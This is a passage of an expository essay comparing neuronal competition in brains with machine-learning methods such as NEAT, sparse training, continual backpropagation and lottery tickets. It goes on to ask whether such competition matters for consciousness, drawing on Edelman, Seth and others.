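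Researchers later applied similar methods to much larger networks. Al-Rawi (2023), in *Is it conceivable that neurogenesis, neural Darwinism, and species evolution could all*, describes a 2017 project at Google that evolved image classifiers on 250 computers. The first generation classified 21.6% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and the best evolved network reached 94.6%. The search took about 90 billion billion calculations. A later version, which discarded the oldest network in the population instead of the worst, reached 97.87%. This rule stops a network with a lucky score from surviving indefinitely. But the later networks were also much larger, so the new rule may not explain the improvement.

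*TensorNEAT* (2025) adapts NEAT to graphics processors. These work most efficiently when they do the same calculation many times at once, which is difficult to arrange when every network in the population has a different shape.

Al-Rawi notes that these methods imitate the evolution of species rather than selection inside a brain. He suggests combining the two, so that networks compete with one another while each gains and loses units as it learns.

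### Connections on a fixed budget

Dynamic sparse training creates competition within a single network by limiting how many connections it can have. The first well-known version, from 2018, was Sparse Evolutionary Training, or SET. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Switch off most of the network's possible connections before training.
2. Train the rest by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
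3. Remove a fraction of the active connections, choosing those with the smallest weights.
4. Add the same number of new connections in random places, each with a weight of zero.
5. Repeat, often changing fewer connections each time so that the wiring settles down.

Suppose the budget allows four connections, with weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. SET removes the last one, because it has the least influence, and adds a new connection at random. A later method, RigL, removes the same connection but, according to *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026), adds the absent connection with the steepest error slope, where a small change in weight would reduce the error fastest.

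The difference between SET and RigL resembles Garson's distinction between selection and construction. SET adds connections at random and keeps the useful ones, whereas RigL adds a connection where it seems likely to help the network. In 2020 Utku Evci and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using networks with 80% of their connections removed.

| Network | Images classified correctly |
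|---|---|
| Sparse, with fixed random wiring | 70.6% |
| Sparse, with SET | 72.9% |
| Sparse, with RigL | 74.6% |
| Full network | 76.8% |

Competition between connections clearly made a sparse network better, and choosing where to grow new ones helped further. But the full network, where connections did not have to compete for places, still did best. Sparse training is attractive mainly because it needs fewer calculations, about a quarter as many for RigL in this test. That saving can be hard to achieve in practice because chips handle complete grids of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones.

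More recently, *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) used the method to adapt already sparse language models to particular tasks. Training such a model sparsely from the start is harder, and *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) calls it underexplored. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), newly added connections made training unstable in models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. The training program normally sizes each weight's steps using a record of its past slopes. A new connection has no record, so its first steps are often much too large. One solution is to start with small steps and increase them gradually. Unlike NEAT's protection of newcomers from older rivals, this protects the rest of the network from disruption by the new connections.

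### Replacing little-used units

A network that keeps training on new tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn. To measure this, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of about equally hard tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of image, such as cats and houses. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

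One cause is that units stop responding. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every image, the gradients for its incoming weights are also zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that, in several types of network, dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell.

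Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, combines gradient descent with occasional replacement of the least useful unit in a layer. After each training step, the program updates every unit's utility:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of output × total size of outgoing weights

This example uses made-up numbers for five units whose outputs and outgoing weights have not changed for a long time.

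| Unit | Size of output | Total size of outgoing weights | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Unit E has the lowest utility, so the program replaces it. E is more active than D, but the next layer hardly uses its output. If the program had ranked units by activity alone, it would have removed D, which matters more. The utility is a running average because a unit might be idle for one image and important for the next. The program removes the lowest-ranked unit to do as little damage as possible to what the network has learned.

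It then gives the new E random incoming weights. Copying A's weights would produce a duplicate, whereas random weights may make E respond to something no other unit detects.

E's outgoing weights start at zero, so the new unit initially has no effect on the network's answers. If E had an output of 0.8 and a random outgoing weight of 0.5, it would add 0.4 to the input of a unit in the next layer. E can still learn, because gradient descent can change its outgoing weights as long as E is active, and can adjust its incoming weights once an outgoing weight is no longer zero.

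But a unit with outgoing weights of zero has a utility of zero, so it would be replaced next. The program therefore protects it for a set period, say 100 updates. Suppose E quickly becomes useful, and its output multiplied by its outgoing weights reaches 0.2, which is higher than D's utility of 0.12. Because utility is a running average, E's is still only 0.08 after 50 updates. If another replacement is due then, the program skips E and replaces D. After 100 updates, E's utility would be 0.127, high enough to rank above D without protection.

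In a second test, Dohare and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and added five categories at a time. Continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in the network's 512-unit last layer, and it protected new units from replacement for 1,000 updates. Once all 100 categories had been added, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss and reached an accuracy of 76.13%.

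Continual backpropagation improved performance, but it is less clear that competition between units was responsible, because the method also supplies fresh random weights. Dohare and colleagues also tested Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise without ranking any units. It helped in both tests, though less than continual backpropagation, and on CIFAR-100 some of the loss remained. This suggests that choosing which units to change is useful, although the two methods differ in other ways.

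Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights, with no added randomness, let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 of the two-image tasks. Their conclusion that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent therefore seems too strong.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) describes a method that prevents units from becoming inactive, without replacing any of them. The method tracks how often each unit is active. It makes a unit slightly easier to activate if the unit is active for less than about half of its inputs, and slightly harder if it is active for more. On the two-image tasks, this adjustment raised the network's accuracy by about one percentage point. The method also beat continual backpropagation on those tasks, on CIFAR-100 and in five of six Atari games, and tied with it in the sixth.

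Replacing units can leave more of them inactive. Robine and colleagues also tested a method called ReDo, which resets units whose activity is low compared with others in the same layer. On CIFAR-100, 62% of the network's units were nearly inactive at the end with ReDo, compared with 50% with no intervention. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on an ordinary learning method in simulated robot tasks. The likely reason is that retaining what they had learned mattered more for those networks than learning new things.

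Continual backpropagation resembles the adult dentate gyrus more than the embryo, because new units keep joining a network that is already working. In both, a good unit or neuron cannot pass on the properties that make it good.

### Growing from a single cell

The methods so far start with a network or a population of units. Developmental programs start with a cell or two and a set of rules for growth. Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*, simulated this in three-dimensional space, beginning with one precursor cell that had five simplified genes:

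1. The precursor divides repeatedly. A gene product builds up over successive divisions, and at a certain level most cells stop dividing and become neurons.
2. Each neuron has an 80% chance of being excitatory and a 20% chance of being inhibitory.
3. Neurons release chemical signals and send out axons in random directions. An axon retracts if the signal around its tip gets too weak and grows again when the signal is strong enough.
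4. Where an axon comes close to another cell's dendrite, they form a synapse.
5. Each neuron scales its incoming weights to reach a target level of activity. Waves of input then strengthen some connections relative to others.

On average, 84% of a neuron's incoming synapses were excitatory, close to the figure of about 85% that biologists find in the cortex. The match is only moderately impressive, because Bauer and colleagues had set the proportion of excitatory cells at 80% and adjusted the growth rules to match data from cats. The more interesting result is that a working circuit emerged although no cell contained a plan of the whole network.

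The finished circuit does involve competition. The excitatory neurons activate inhibitory ones, which suppress the whole group. Only the neurons with the strongest input stay active, and the rest stop firing but survive.

Later work applies the same idea to machine learning. In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019), Raghavan and Thomson grew a layered network from one cell. Waves of spontaneous activity in its first layer trained the connections to the second. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023), every neuron contains a copy of the same small control network, which uses messages from neighbouring neurons to determine how the larger network grows. This method builds a network's structure during a single lifetime, whereas NEAT changes it from one generation to the next. In 2024 Erwan Plantec, Sebastian Risi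 and colleagues extended the method so that connections could also form and disappear as the network gained experience.

These programs show that a small set of local rules can build a network. They are not evidence that competition improves one, because they rely mostly on growth.

### Ranking units or letting each one reach its limit

The answers to the four questions vary a good deal between these systems.

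| System | What varies | What is scarce | What is lost or amplified | What is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Neural Gas | Units' positions | Places in the network | The weakest units disappear | Positions, blended from two parents |
| Stepanik's letter groups | Weights within groups | Groups to store patterns | Common patterns replace rare ones | Groups' weights |
| NEAT | Wiring and weights | Places in the population | Low-scoring networks disappear | Networks, with mutations |
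| Sparse training | Which connections exist | Connections | Small weights disappear | Nothing |
| Continual backpropagation | Incoming weights | Places in a layer | The least useful units disappear | Nothing |
| Bauer and colleagues' simulation | Cell types, positions and branches | No fixed supply | Axons retract and some synapses strengthen | The precursor's genes, at each division |

In most of these networks, an outside rule ranks the competitors and deletes the lowest. A living sympathetic neuron dies when its own survival signal gets too weak, and nothing in the ganglion has to compare it with every other neuron. Continual backpropagation will replace a unit on schedule even if all five in the example are doing well, whereas a threshold could keep all five or remove them all.

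One of the two versions of Evolutionary Neural Gas is slightly closer to biology, because a unit's distance from the inputs affects its own chance of reproducing. But when the program has to remove a unit, it still searches the whole network for the weakest.

Each axon in Bauer and colleagues' simulation follows its own local signal and retracts when that signal drops below a threshold. However, one axon does not use up the signal that another needs, so an axon can fail without a rival having succeeded. A method that Vivek Farias and Adam Jozefiak published in 2025 also evaluates each unit separately. According to Robine and colleagues, it resets a unit that has been inactive for an unusually long time for that unit. These units do not compete for a shared resource either.

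None of these systems combines the two features that the neurotrophic hypothesis requires, which are that units use up a shared supply and that a unit dies when its share is too small. A programmer could add both to an ordinary network by giving each layer a fixed amount of "trophic factor" to divide among its units and removing those that get too little. Comparing that network with one that loses the same number of randomly chosen units would show whether this competition improves learning.

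## Do gradient-trained networks lack selection?

Most artificial networks in use never add or remove a unit during training. Gradient descent only changes their weights, and it differs from selection in at least three ways. First, backpropagation gives every weight its own correction, with a direction and a size, which is closer to Edelman's tailor than to his shop full of suits. Second, a unit stays in the network even if it is useless. Third, training does not choose among existing variants. When the single unit described earlier moved its weight from 0.5 to 0.9, there was no existing weight of 0.9 to select. In the Price equation, all of that improvement belongs to the last term, which measures changes in the members themselves.

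This is a fair description of the training procedure. But selection and gradient descent share a good deal of their mathematics, and brains may use error gradients too.

### A selection step that is also a gradient step

*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) sets out the standard model of selection, in which a variant's new share of the population is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. If three variants start with equal shares and have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, the average payoff is 2, so their shares become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

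A version of gradient descent gives the same result. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, compared ordinary gradient descent, which adds a correction to each weight, with a method that multiplies each weight by a factor. For shares that must sum to one, the rule is

new share = old share × exp(step size × slope of reward) / total

where the total is the sum of the top line over all the variants. Let the reward be the average logarithm of payoff, so that the slope for each variant is the logarithm of its own payoff. With a step size of 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm.

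| Payoff | Slope of reward | Multiplier | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) places this method in a family that generalises gradient descent by changing how it measures the distance between old and new weights. Ordinary gradient descent would move each share in the same direction as this method does, but by a different amount. With a step size of 0.1 and an adjustment to keep the sum at one, the shares would become 27%, 34% and 38%.

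The two rules differ most when a variant is absent. Multiplication can't raise a share from zero, however good the variant would be, but ordinary gradient descent can raise a weight from zero. Multiplication also makes rare variants rarer very quickly. After ten rounds, the variant with a payoff of 1 has about 1/60,000 of the population, and it would recover slowly if conditions changed in its favour. Warmuth (2010), in *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates*, treats this loss as a drawback that comes with fast learning.

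Two processes can share an equation without sharing a mechanism. Fernando and colleagues found that a version of Hebb's rule almost matches an equation for molecules that replicate and mutate, but only for a peculiar choice of values. They point out that nothing replicates when a computer solves the equation. The mathematical match also covers only part of evolution. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the similar link between selection and Bayes' theorem holds only without mutation and in infinite populations.

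*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits natural selection and most training methods into one formula. The formula's main term multiplies the slope of performance by a "metric", which determines how far the system moves in each direction for a given slope. In a population, the metric is the variation among its members. Suppose performance rises with each of two traits at a slope of 1, but the population varies only in the first trait, with a variance of 0.04. Selection raises the average of the first trait by 0.04 and leaves the second unchanged, whereas gradient descent with a step size of 0.04 raises both by 0.04.

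Frank calls the formula a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it is not evidence that evolution and machine learning work alike. But it does make precise how what each process requires differs. Gradient descent needs only a nonzero gradient, whereas selection can change a population only in traits on which its members already differ.

### Competition during ordinary training

Ordinary gradient descent can favour some paths through a network over others. Suppose a network's output is the weighted sum of two inputs with values of 2 and 1, the target output is 1, and both weights start at 0.01. Changing the first weight affects the output twice as much as changing the second, so gradient descent adjusts it twice as much at each step. After many small steps, the weights end at about 0.40 and 0.20.

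If each input instead passes through two weights in a row, all starting at 0.1, each path still starts with a combined strength of 0.01. But the correction to each weight is now proportional to the other weight on its path, so a path grows faster as it gets stronger. The combined strengths end at about 0.47 and 0.07.

This is differential amplification. The paths also share a limited resource, the error that remains to be corrected. A path that grows quickly reduces that error, so the other path receives smaller corrections. Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth showed in 2020 that gradient descent on paired weights like these can reproduce the multiplicative rule. Networks with many layers are much more complicated, but they also multiply weights along each path. Standard training therefore contains selection in at least one sense, although nothing in it dies or is copied.

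### Evolution that follows a gradient

Selection can also follow a gradient without anyone calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple form of neuroevolution. A program adds a small random number to each weight in a network and keeps the new weights only if the error has not increased.

Suppose the error falls by 4 for each unit increase in one weight and by 3 for each unit increase in another. A mutation the program keeps may well move one weight the wrong way. But if typical mutations are about 0.01, the average change per attempt is 0.0032 for the first weight and 0.0024 for the second. These are in the same 4 to 3 ratio as the slopes, so the average change is in the direction of steepest descent.

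Whitelam and colleagues proved that this holds for a network of any design as the mutations become vanishingly small. The average path is then a form of gradient descent in which step length does not depend on the slope's steepness. If the program also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls as the harm increases, the average path is ordinary gradient descent. They checked the first result with networks of 90 and 7,489 adjustable values that learned to reproduce a wave. Averages over 1,000 runs of the smaller network and 100 of the larger closely followed gradient descent.

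The match is noisy in a single run and fails when mutations are large. The proof covers one network at a time, and excludes populations that exchange information and mutations that change the wiring. So it doesn't apply to NEAT, or to the copying that worked so well in the search for a robot controller.

Backpropagation is also far more efficient than mutation and selection because it finds the downhill direction directly. In a network with a million weights, the average downhill movement is only about 1/2,500 of the length of a typical mutation, and the rest is noise. This is a strong practical reason to prefer backpropagation, but it may be impossible to tell from a network's final weights which method produced them.

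### Lottery tickets

Gradient descent needs some initial variation. If two units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, backpropagation gives them identical corrections, so they remain duplicates. Programmers avoid this by starting with random weights.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, interpret training as selection from this initial variety, in which gradient descent amplifies the random patterns of weights that reduce error and weakens the others. They say this selection happens only once, because nothing renews the variation without disturbing what the network has learned, and that this is why networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Their interpretation accounts for the importance of the starting weights, but it leaves out the new values that weights acquire during training.

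The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, is easier to test. It states that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. They looked for these "winning tickets" as follows:

1. Train the full network.
2. Remove the connections with the smallest weights.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original random values.
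4. Train the smaller network, and repeat if necessary.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) reports that networks for small image-recognition tasks contain "winning tickets", subnetworks with less than 10–20% of the original weights that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting values. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, so the tickets seem to have succeeded partly because of lucky starting values.

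The lottery ticket hypothesis has held up less well in larger networks. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that the weights' original values gave no advantage over new random ones when they trained with the larger step sizes that usually work best. Frankle, Carbin and their colleagues then found that tickets in larger networks worked if they reset the weights to the values they had after a short period of training. Part of the advantage must therefore arise early in training.

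In 2020 Utku Evci and colleagues found that winning tickets tend to relearn the solution that the full network had reached. The choice of connections may therefore reflect the result of the first training as well as the luck of the starting weights. Finding a good subnetwork after training also does not prove that the full network learned by selecting it.

A network can also learn a task just by selecting which connections to keep, without changing their weights. Suppose a unit has three inputs of 1 and random weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5, so its output is 1.0. If the right answer is 1.4, removing the second connection corrects the output. In 2019 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues applied this kind of selection to a large network with fixed random weights and found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller trained network. They gave every connection a score,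 kept those with the highest scores and adjusted the scores by an approximate form of gradient descent, so the gradient determined which connections stayed.

### Do brains learn by gradients?

The contrast would also weaken if mature brains learned by something like backpropagation. A synapse may influence behaviour only through a long chain of other cells, which makes it hard to determine how that synapse should change (the credit assignment problem). Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks, but *Local processors*, a 2026 review, explains why many biologists doubt that brains use it. Brains would need feedback connections that mirror the forward ones and error signals that travel back through every layer.

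Modellers have removed some of these obstacles. One method, feedback alignment, gives the feedback connections their own weights, so they need not mirror the forward ones. But according to *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026), most such methods still let a neuron excite some cells and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do, or rely on error signals that can be positive or negative. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a more realistic network that calculates errors in the dendrites by comparing excitation from higher areas with inhibition from nearby interneurons. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026), Max, Jaras and colleagues built a model of several cortical areas that carries out backpropagation using separate error neurons. These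 models show that cortex-like circuits could follow error gradients, but real circuits may work differently.

The best experimental evidence comes from mice that learned to control a brain-computer interface. As MIT explains, researchers normally do not know how each neuron contributes to behaviour, so they cannot say what correction it ought to receive. With an interface, the experimenters decide how each neuron's activity affects the outcome. Francioni and colleagues found that signals in the dendrites of cortical neurons differed in sign depending on the neuron's role in the task. The signals predicted how activity would change during learning, and disrupting them with light disrupted learning.

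This is evidence against the idea that the mature cortex learns only from a single signal broadcast to every neuron, like the value signal in Edelman's automata. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation in particular. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, an earlier version of the study, notes that other proposed learning rules also give neurons individual signals.

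Dendrites can carry different information from cell bodies. According to a review published by eLife, Scheib and colleagues recorded activity in both while mice licked to the left or right after a sound. Signals in the outermost dendrites closely followed the sound, while those in the cell bodies more often coincided with tongue movements. A separate signal is useful for teaching a neuron, but it doesn't necessarily represent an error.

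*Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) cites a general argument from Blake Richards and Konrad Kording that brains must follow gradients to some extent. If learning proceeds by small changes in synapses, those changes must align partly with some gradient, just as a hiker whose short steps keep taking her lower must be walking at least partly downhill. But this is true of any learning that works in small steps, including selection among synapses, so the argument does not help decide between gradient learning and selection.

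Sebastian Seung's "hedonistic synapse", which Fernando and colleagues discuss, shows how selection and gradient learning can combine. The synapse releases its transmitter unpredictably. Release becomes more likely when a reward follows a release, and less likely when a reward follows a failure to release. Over many trials, the synapse tends to climb the gradient of reward, using only random variation and a single shared reward signal.

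The strengths of real synapses may offer a clue about how they change. Most are weak, a few are very strong, and their logarithms often follow a bell curve. The 2023 paper argues that gradient descent with its usual measure of distance does not fit this pattern, and that other measures fit it better. Multiplicative changes, like those in the three-variant example, can produce such a distribution. This evidence is indirect because random growth and shrinkage could also produce it.

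Current evidence therefore supports the idea that at least some mature neurons receive individual teaching signals, but the learning rule is still uncertain. This is compatible with the evidence that neurons compete for survival in the embryo, because a brain could use selection to build a circuit and something closer to gradient descent to adjust it.

### What software can and cannot change

Many of the differences between standard training and the living cases are differences of algorithm, and programmers can remove them.

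| Missing from standard training | How software can supply it |
|---|---|
| Loss of units | Delete the least useful ones |
| A limited supply | Make units share a fixed total |
| New variation | Add random units or mutate the weights |
| Copying | Let better networks reproduce |
| Learning without individual corrections | Broadcast one reward signal |

Fernando and colleagues quote Maynard Smith, who described an algorithm as a set of rules that gives the same result on any suitable machine. Arithmetic works the same with pencil and paper, gear wheels or jets of water. If selection is an algorithm in this sense, it does not require living cells.

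Other differences are physical. A neuron uses energy, replaces its own proteins and can destroy itself. When a program deletes an artificial unit, the chip is unharmed and the program can reuse the memory. The programmer can also restore the unit from a saved file, but nobody can restore a dead neuron.

Making the units compete for simulated trophic factor would not change this, because the computer's power supply would keep both winners and losers running. Even a detailed simulation of a neuron's metabolism would not make the computer depend on that metabolism.

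The physical difference could also disappear without any change to the training rule. Engineers could, in principle, build a machine that had to find its own energy and repair its own parts, and still train its controller by backpropagation. The controller's units would still not compete for survival. Conversely, a network whose units compete and reproduce can run on an ordinary computer that does nothing to maintain itself.

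## Does competition among living neurons matter for consciousness?

Anyone who argues that gradient-trained networks cannot be conscious because their units never compete to survive needs four premises:

1. Living neurons compete to survive.
2. This competition makes a brain's activity selective.
3. Networks trained by gradient descent lack that selective character.
4. Consciousness requires it.

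Edelman comes closest to accepting all four premises, but he gave neuron death a minor role and expected people to build conscious machines one day. Other writers accept one or two, often for reasons unrelated to competition among neurons.

The evidence for different premises concerns different kinds of selection.

| What competes | When it happens in a brain | Do gradient-trained networks lack it? | Evidence that consciousness needs it |
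|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, and the losers die | Mostly during development | Yes, in standard training | Very little |
| Synapses, and some strengthen relative to others | Throughout life | Only partly, since paths through a network compete to correct the error | Indirect |
| Patterns of activity, and one dominates for a moment | Throughout waking life | It depends on the network's design | Some, from experiments on perception |

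Binocular rivalry is an example of competing patterns. Each eye looks at a different picture, and the viewer sees one of them for a few seconds, then the other. No neuron has to die for this to happen. Someone who cites chick embryos to show that neurons compete, and binocular rivalry to show that consciousness involves competition, is describing two different processes.

### Edelman's remembered present

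In the interview *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), Edelman described two levels of consciousness. Primary consciousness, which he thought dogs and lions have, is the experience of a single scene over a few seconds at most. He called this scene the remembered present. Higher-order consciousness needs language and lets people think about their past, their plans and the fact that they are conscious.

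Edelman explained primary consciousness in four steps:

1. Maps in the brain sort incoming signals into categories, such as a kind of sound.
2. Value systems respond to what matters to the animal.
3. Areas nearer the front of the brain store memories that link categories with values.
4. Reentry connects these memories with what the animal is perceiving now.

His example is an animal that hears a rush through the grass at dusk. If it can connect the sound with the image of a tiger, it runs.

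In this account, selection explains how the animal acquires useful categories and memories, and reentry explains how it experiences them as one scene. Edelman, Gally and Baars argue in *Biology of consciousness* (2011) that evolution could hardly have supplied instructions for every new situation, so a theory of consciousness must rest on a selectional theory of the brain. Even if they are right, their theory needs selection among circuits and synapses, and their summary of developmental selection doesn't mention neuron death. Edelman did attribute the values to a struggle to survive, but he meant the survival of animals during evolution.

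Edelman did not completely separate selection from reentry. Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes his 2003 description of reentry as itself "a selectional process", because it favours circuits that are active in synchrony. By contrast, he called feedback instructional because it carries an error signal. Backpropagation also relies on errors, so this is the closest he comes to claiming that gradient-trained networks lack something important.

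But reentry is a property of the finished circuit, however it was trained. Programmers can build a network with two-way connections and still train it with an error signal, using gradient descent. If a network has no reentry, the cause is its wiring, and adding competition between units would not fix that.

### The dynamic core

In 1998 Edelman and Giulio Tononi developed the theory further, proposing that conscious experience depends on a "dynamic core", a shifting set of neuronal groups, mostly in the cortex and thalamus. For a few hundred milliseconds, these groups interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Then some drop out and others join.

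The core has to be both integrated, with strong links between its parts, and differentiated, with a very large number of possible patterns. For example, eight light switches that flip independently have 256 possible patterns, but they have no influence on one another. If all eight always flip together, they are fully linked but have only two patterns.

Tononi and Edelman used information theory to measure integration. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a neuron that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. The integration of a group is the sum of its members' entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Suppose three such neurons always match. Their separate entropies total 3 bits, but the group has only 1 bit because it is either all on or all off, so its integration is 2 bits. If the group shares 0.5 bits of information with the rest of the brain, the ratio of internal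 to external interaction is 2/0.5 = 4. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the neurons form a cluster. These three would still make a very poor core because they have only two joint states.

Ramesh Srinivasan and colleagues tested part of this idea in 1999 using binocular rivalry. The image shown to each eye flickered at its own rate, so the researchers could identify the brain's response to each image from magnetic signals at the same rate. When a person consciously saw an image, the signals it produced in distant parts of the cortex became more coordinated. This is good evidence that widespread coordination accompanies conscious perception, but it doesn't show that the coordinated circuits had to arise through competition.

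In 2005, Seth and Baars compared neural Darwinism with 16 widely recognised properties of consciousness and concluded that it fit them well, although no theory explained all of them. Agreement with known properties is a fairly weak test because several theories can pass it. Predicting new results is a harder test. Edelman and Baars linked the core to global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested one version of that theory on 256 people. Some predictions held, but the expected burst of activity when an image disappeared was mostly missing.

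### Edelman's conscious artefact

In *Conscious artifacts*, a recording from July 2005, Edelman predicted that people would build a conscious machine. He thought it would have a different kind of consciousness from ours because its body would be different.

*Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) describes a 2006 meeting at which Edelman told his research group that it was time to build a conscious artifact. Krichmar recalls that until then Edelman had thought the project either impossible or not worthwhile. The 2005 recording makes it more likely that he thought it not worthwhile.

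At the meeting Edelman listed ten steps:

1. Reentrant connections
2. A system modelled on the thalamus and cortex
3. Value systems
4. A suitable body
5. Control of movement
6. Learning that generalises to new tasks
7. Communication
8. Thought
9. Language
10. "Kindergarten"

None of these steps involves neurons competing to survive. The last step was to teach the machine through experience, because its abilities would be too much to load at the start. Edelman therefore thought that a conscious machine would need a history of its own, at least in practice.

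Edelman told Kruglinski in 2009 that a conscious machine "won't be living". He defined life as copying DNA and reproducing under natural selection, so a machine could be conscious without being alive. A computer would simulate its brain. By then his institute had a model with a million simulated neurons and almost half a billion synapses. The model stayed active even without input, and Edelman thought a conscious machine would need this spontaneous activity.

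Edelman's willingness to accept a simulated brain fits his view of experience. He and his colleagues identify the felt qualities of experience with distinctions that the core makes, such as between blue and warm. If experience consists of making such distinctions, a machine that makes them in the right way could have it too. Philosophers such as David Chalmers object that this doesn't explain why making a distinction should feel like anything. Edelman thought it was a mistake to demand that further explanation.

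In 2011 Edelman and his colleagues suggested mental imagery, such as rotating an object in the mind, as a benchmark. Some of them later built a robot that learned a mental rotation task using simulated neurons. Few people would call the robot conscious on that basis. Krichmar wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet combined all ten steps in one system.

### Changeux and the limits of the brain

In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), the philosophers Michele Farisco and Kathinka Evers, writing with Changeux, emphasise that human brains go on developing for about 25 years after birth. About half of the brain's synapses form during this time, in successive waves of growth and selection. Learning to read, for example, leaves measurable differences in the connections between brain areas. Artificial systems have no strict equivalent of this development, though Farisco and colleagues acknowledge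 that some networks grow, vary and undergo selection.

They recommend brain mechanisms as a guide for engineers but do not claim that artificial consciousness requires them. They divide consciousness into four levels and attribute the lowest to rats and mice. In 2024 they thought that artificial systems might reach that level or have some features of the next. If so, the lowest level of consciousness doesn't require the long period of synapse selection that shapes a human brain.

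Farisco and colleagues also suggest that scarcity could matter in a different way. Nerve impulses travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, a signal from the senses may take 300 milliseconds to become conscious, and people can hold only about seven items in mind. Conscious processing may be a way for a brain with these limits to combine the most important information. A computer with far more speed and memory might do the same tasks without consciousness.

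Here pieces of information compete for scarce processing capacity. Programmers could impose a similar limit on a network without letting any of its units die. We don't know whether that would make consciousness more likely, because limited capacity could be why consciousness evolved and still not be enough to produce it.

### Theories that tie consciousness to life

Anil Seth joined Edelman's institute in 2001 and called Edelman his mentor in an obituary, *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014). Seth now defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living organisms. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he argued that the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and moods are part of how an animal experiences this regulation. In a living thing, he added, regulation extends down to the metabolism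 of every cell, so one cannot cleanly separate a program from the material that runs it. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that conscious AI is more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

Evan Thompson's 2007 book *Mind in Life* starts from autopoiesis, a living system's ability to keep making its own parts. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar counts as food only because the bacterium has to maintain itself. Thompson treats this as a very simple precursor of mind, but he doesn't infer that bacteria are conscious.

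Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that the metabolism of living cells matters to the existence of minds. He has since also emphasised large-scale patterns in the brain, such as rhythms and electrical fields that affect many neurons at once. Ordinary computer chips don't have these patterns, even when they run a program that represents them.

Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine gave several reasons in 2023 to doubt that language models were conscious. The models had no body in contact with the world, and they lacked the kind of circuit that links the thalamus and cortex in mammals. Their existence also did not depend on their actions, whereas an animal that acts badly may die.

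| View | What consciousness depends on | Role of competition between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Reentry, in a brain shaped by selection | Mainly between groups and synapses |
| Seth | Metabolism and regulation of the body | None required |
| Thompson | Self-maintenance | None required |
| Godfrey-Smith | Metabolism and large-scale activity | None required |
| Aru, Larkum and Shine | A body, brain-like circuits and self-maintenance | None required |

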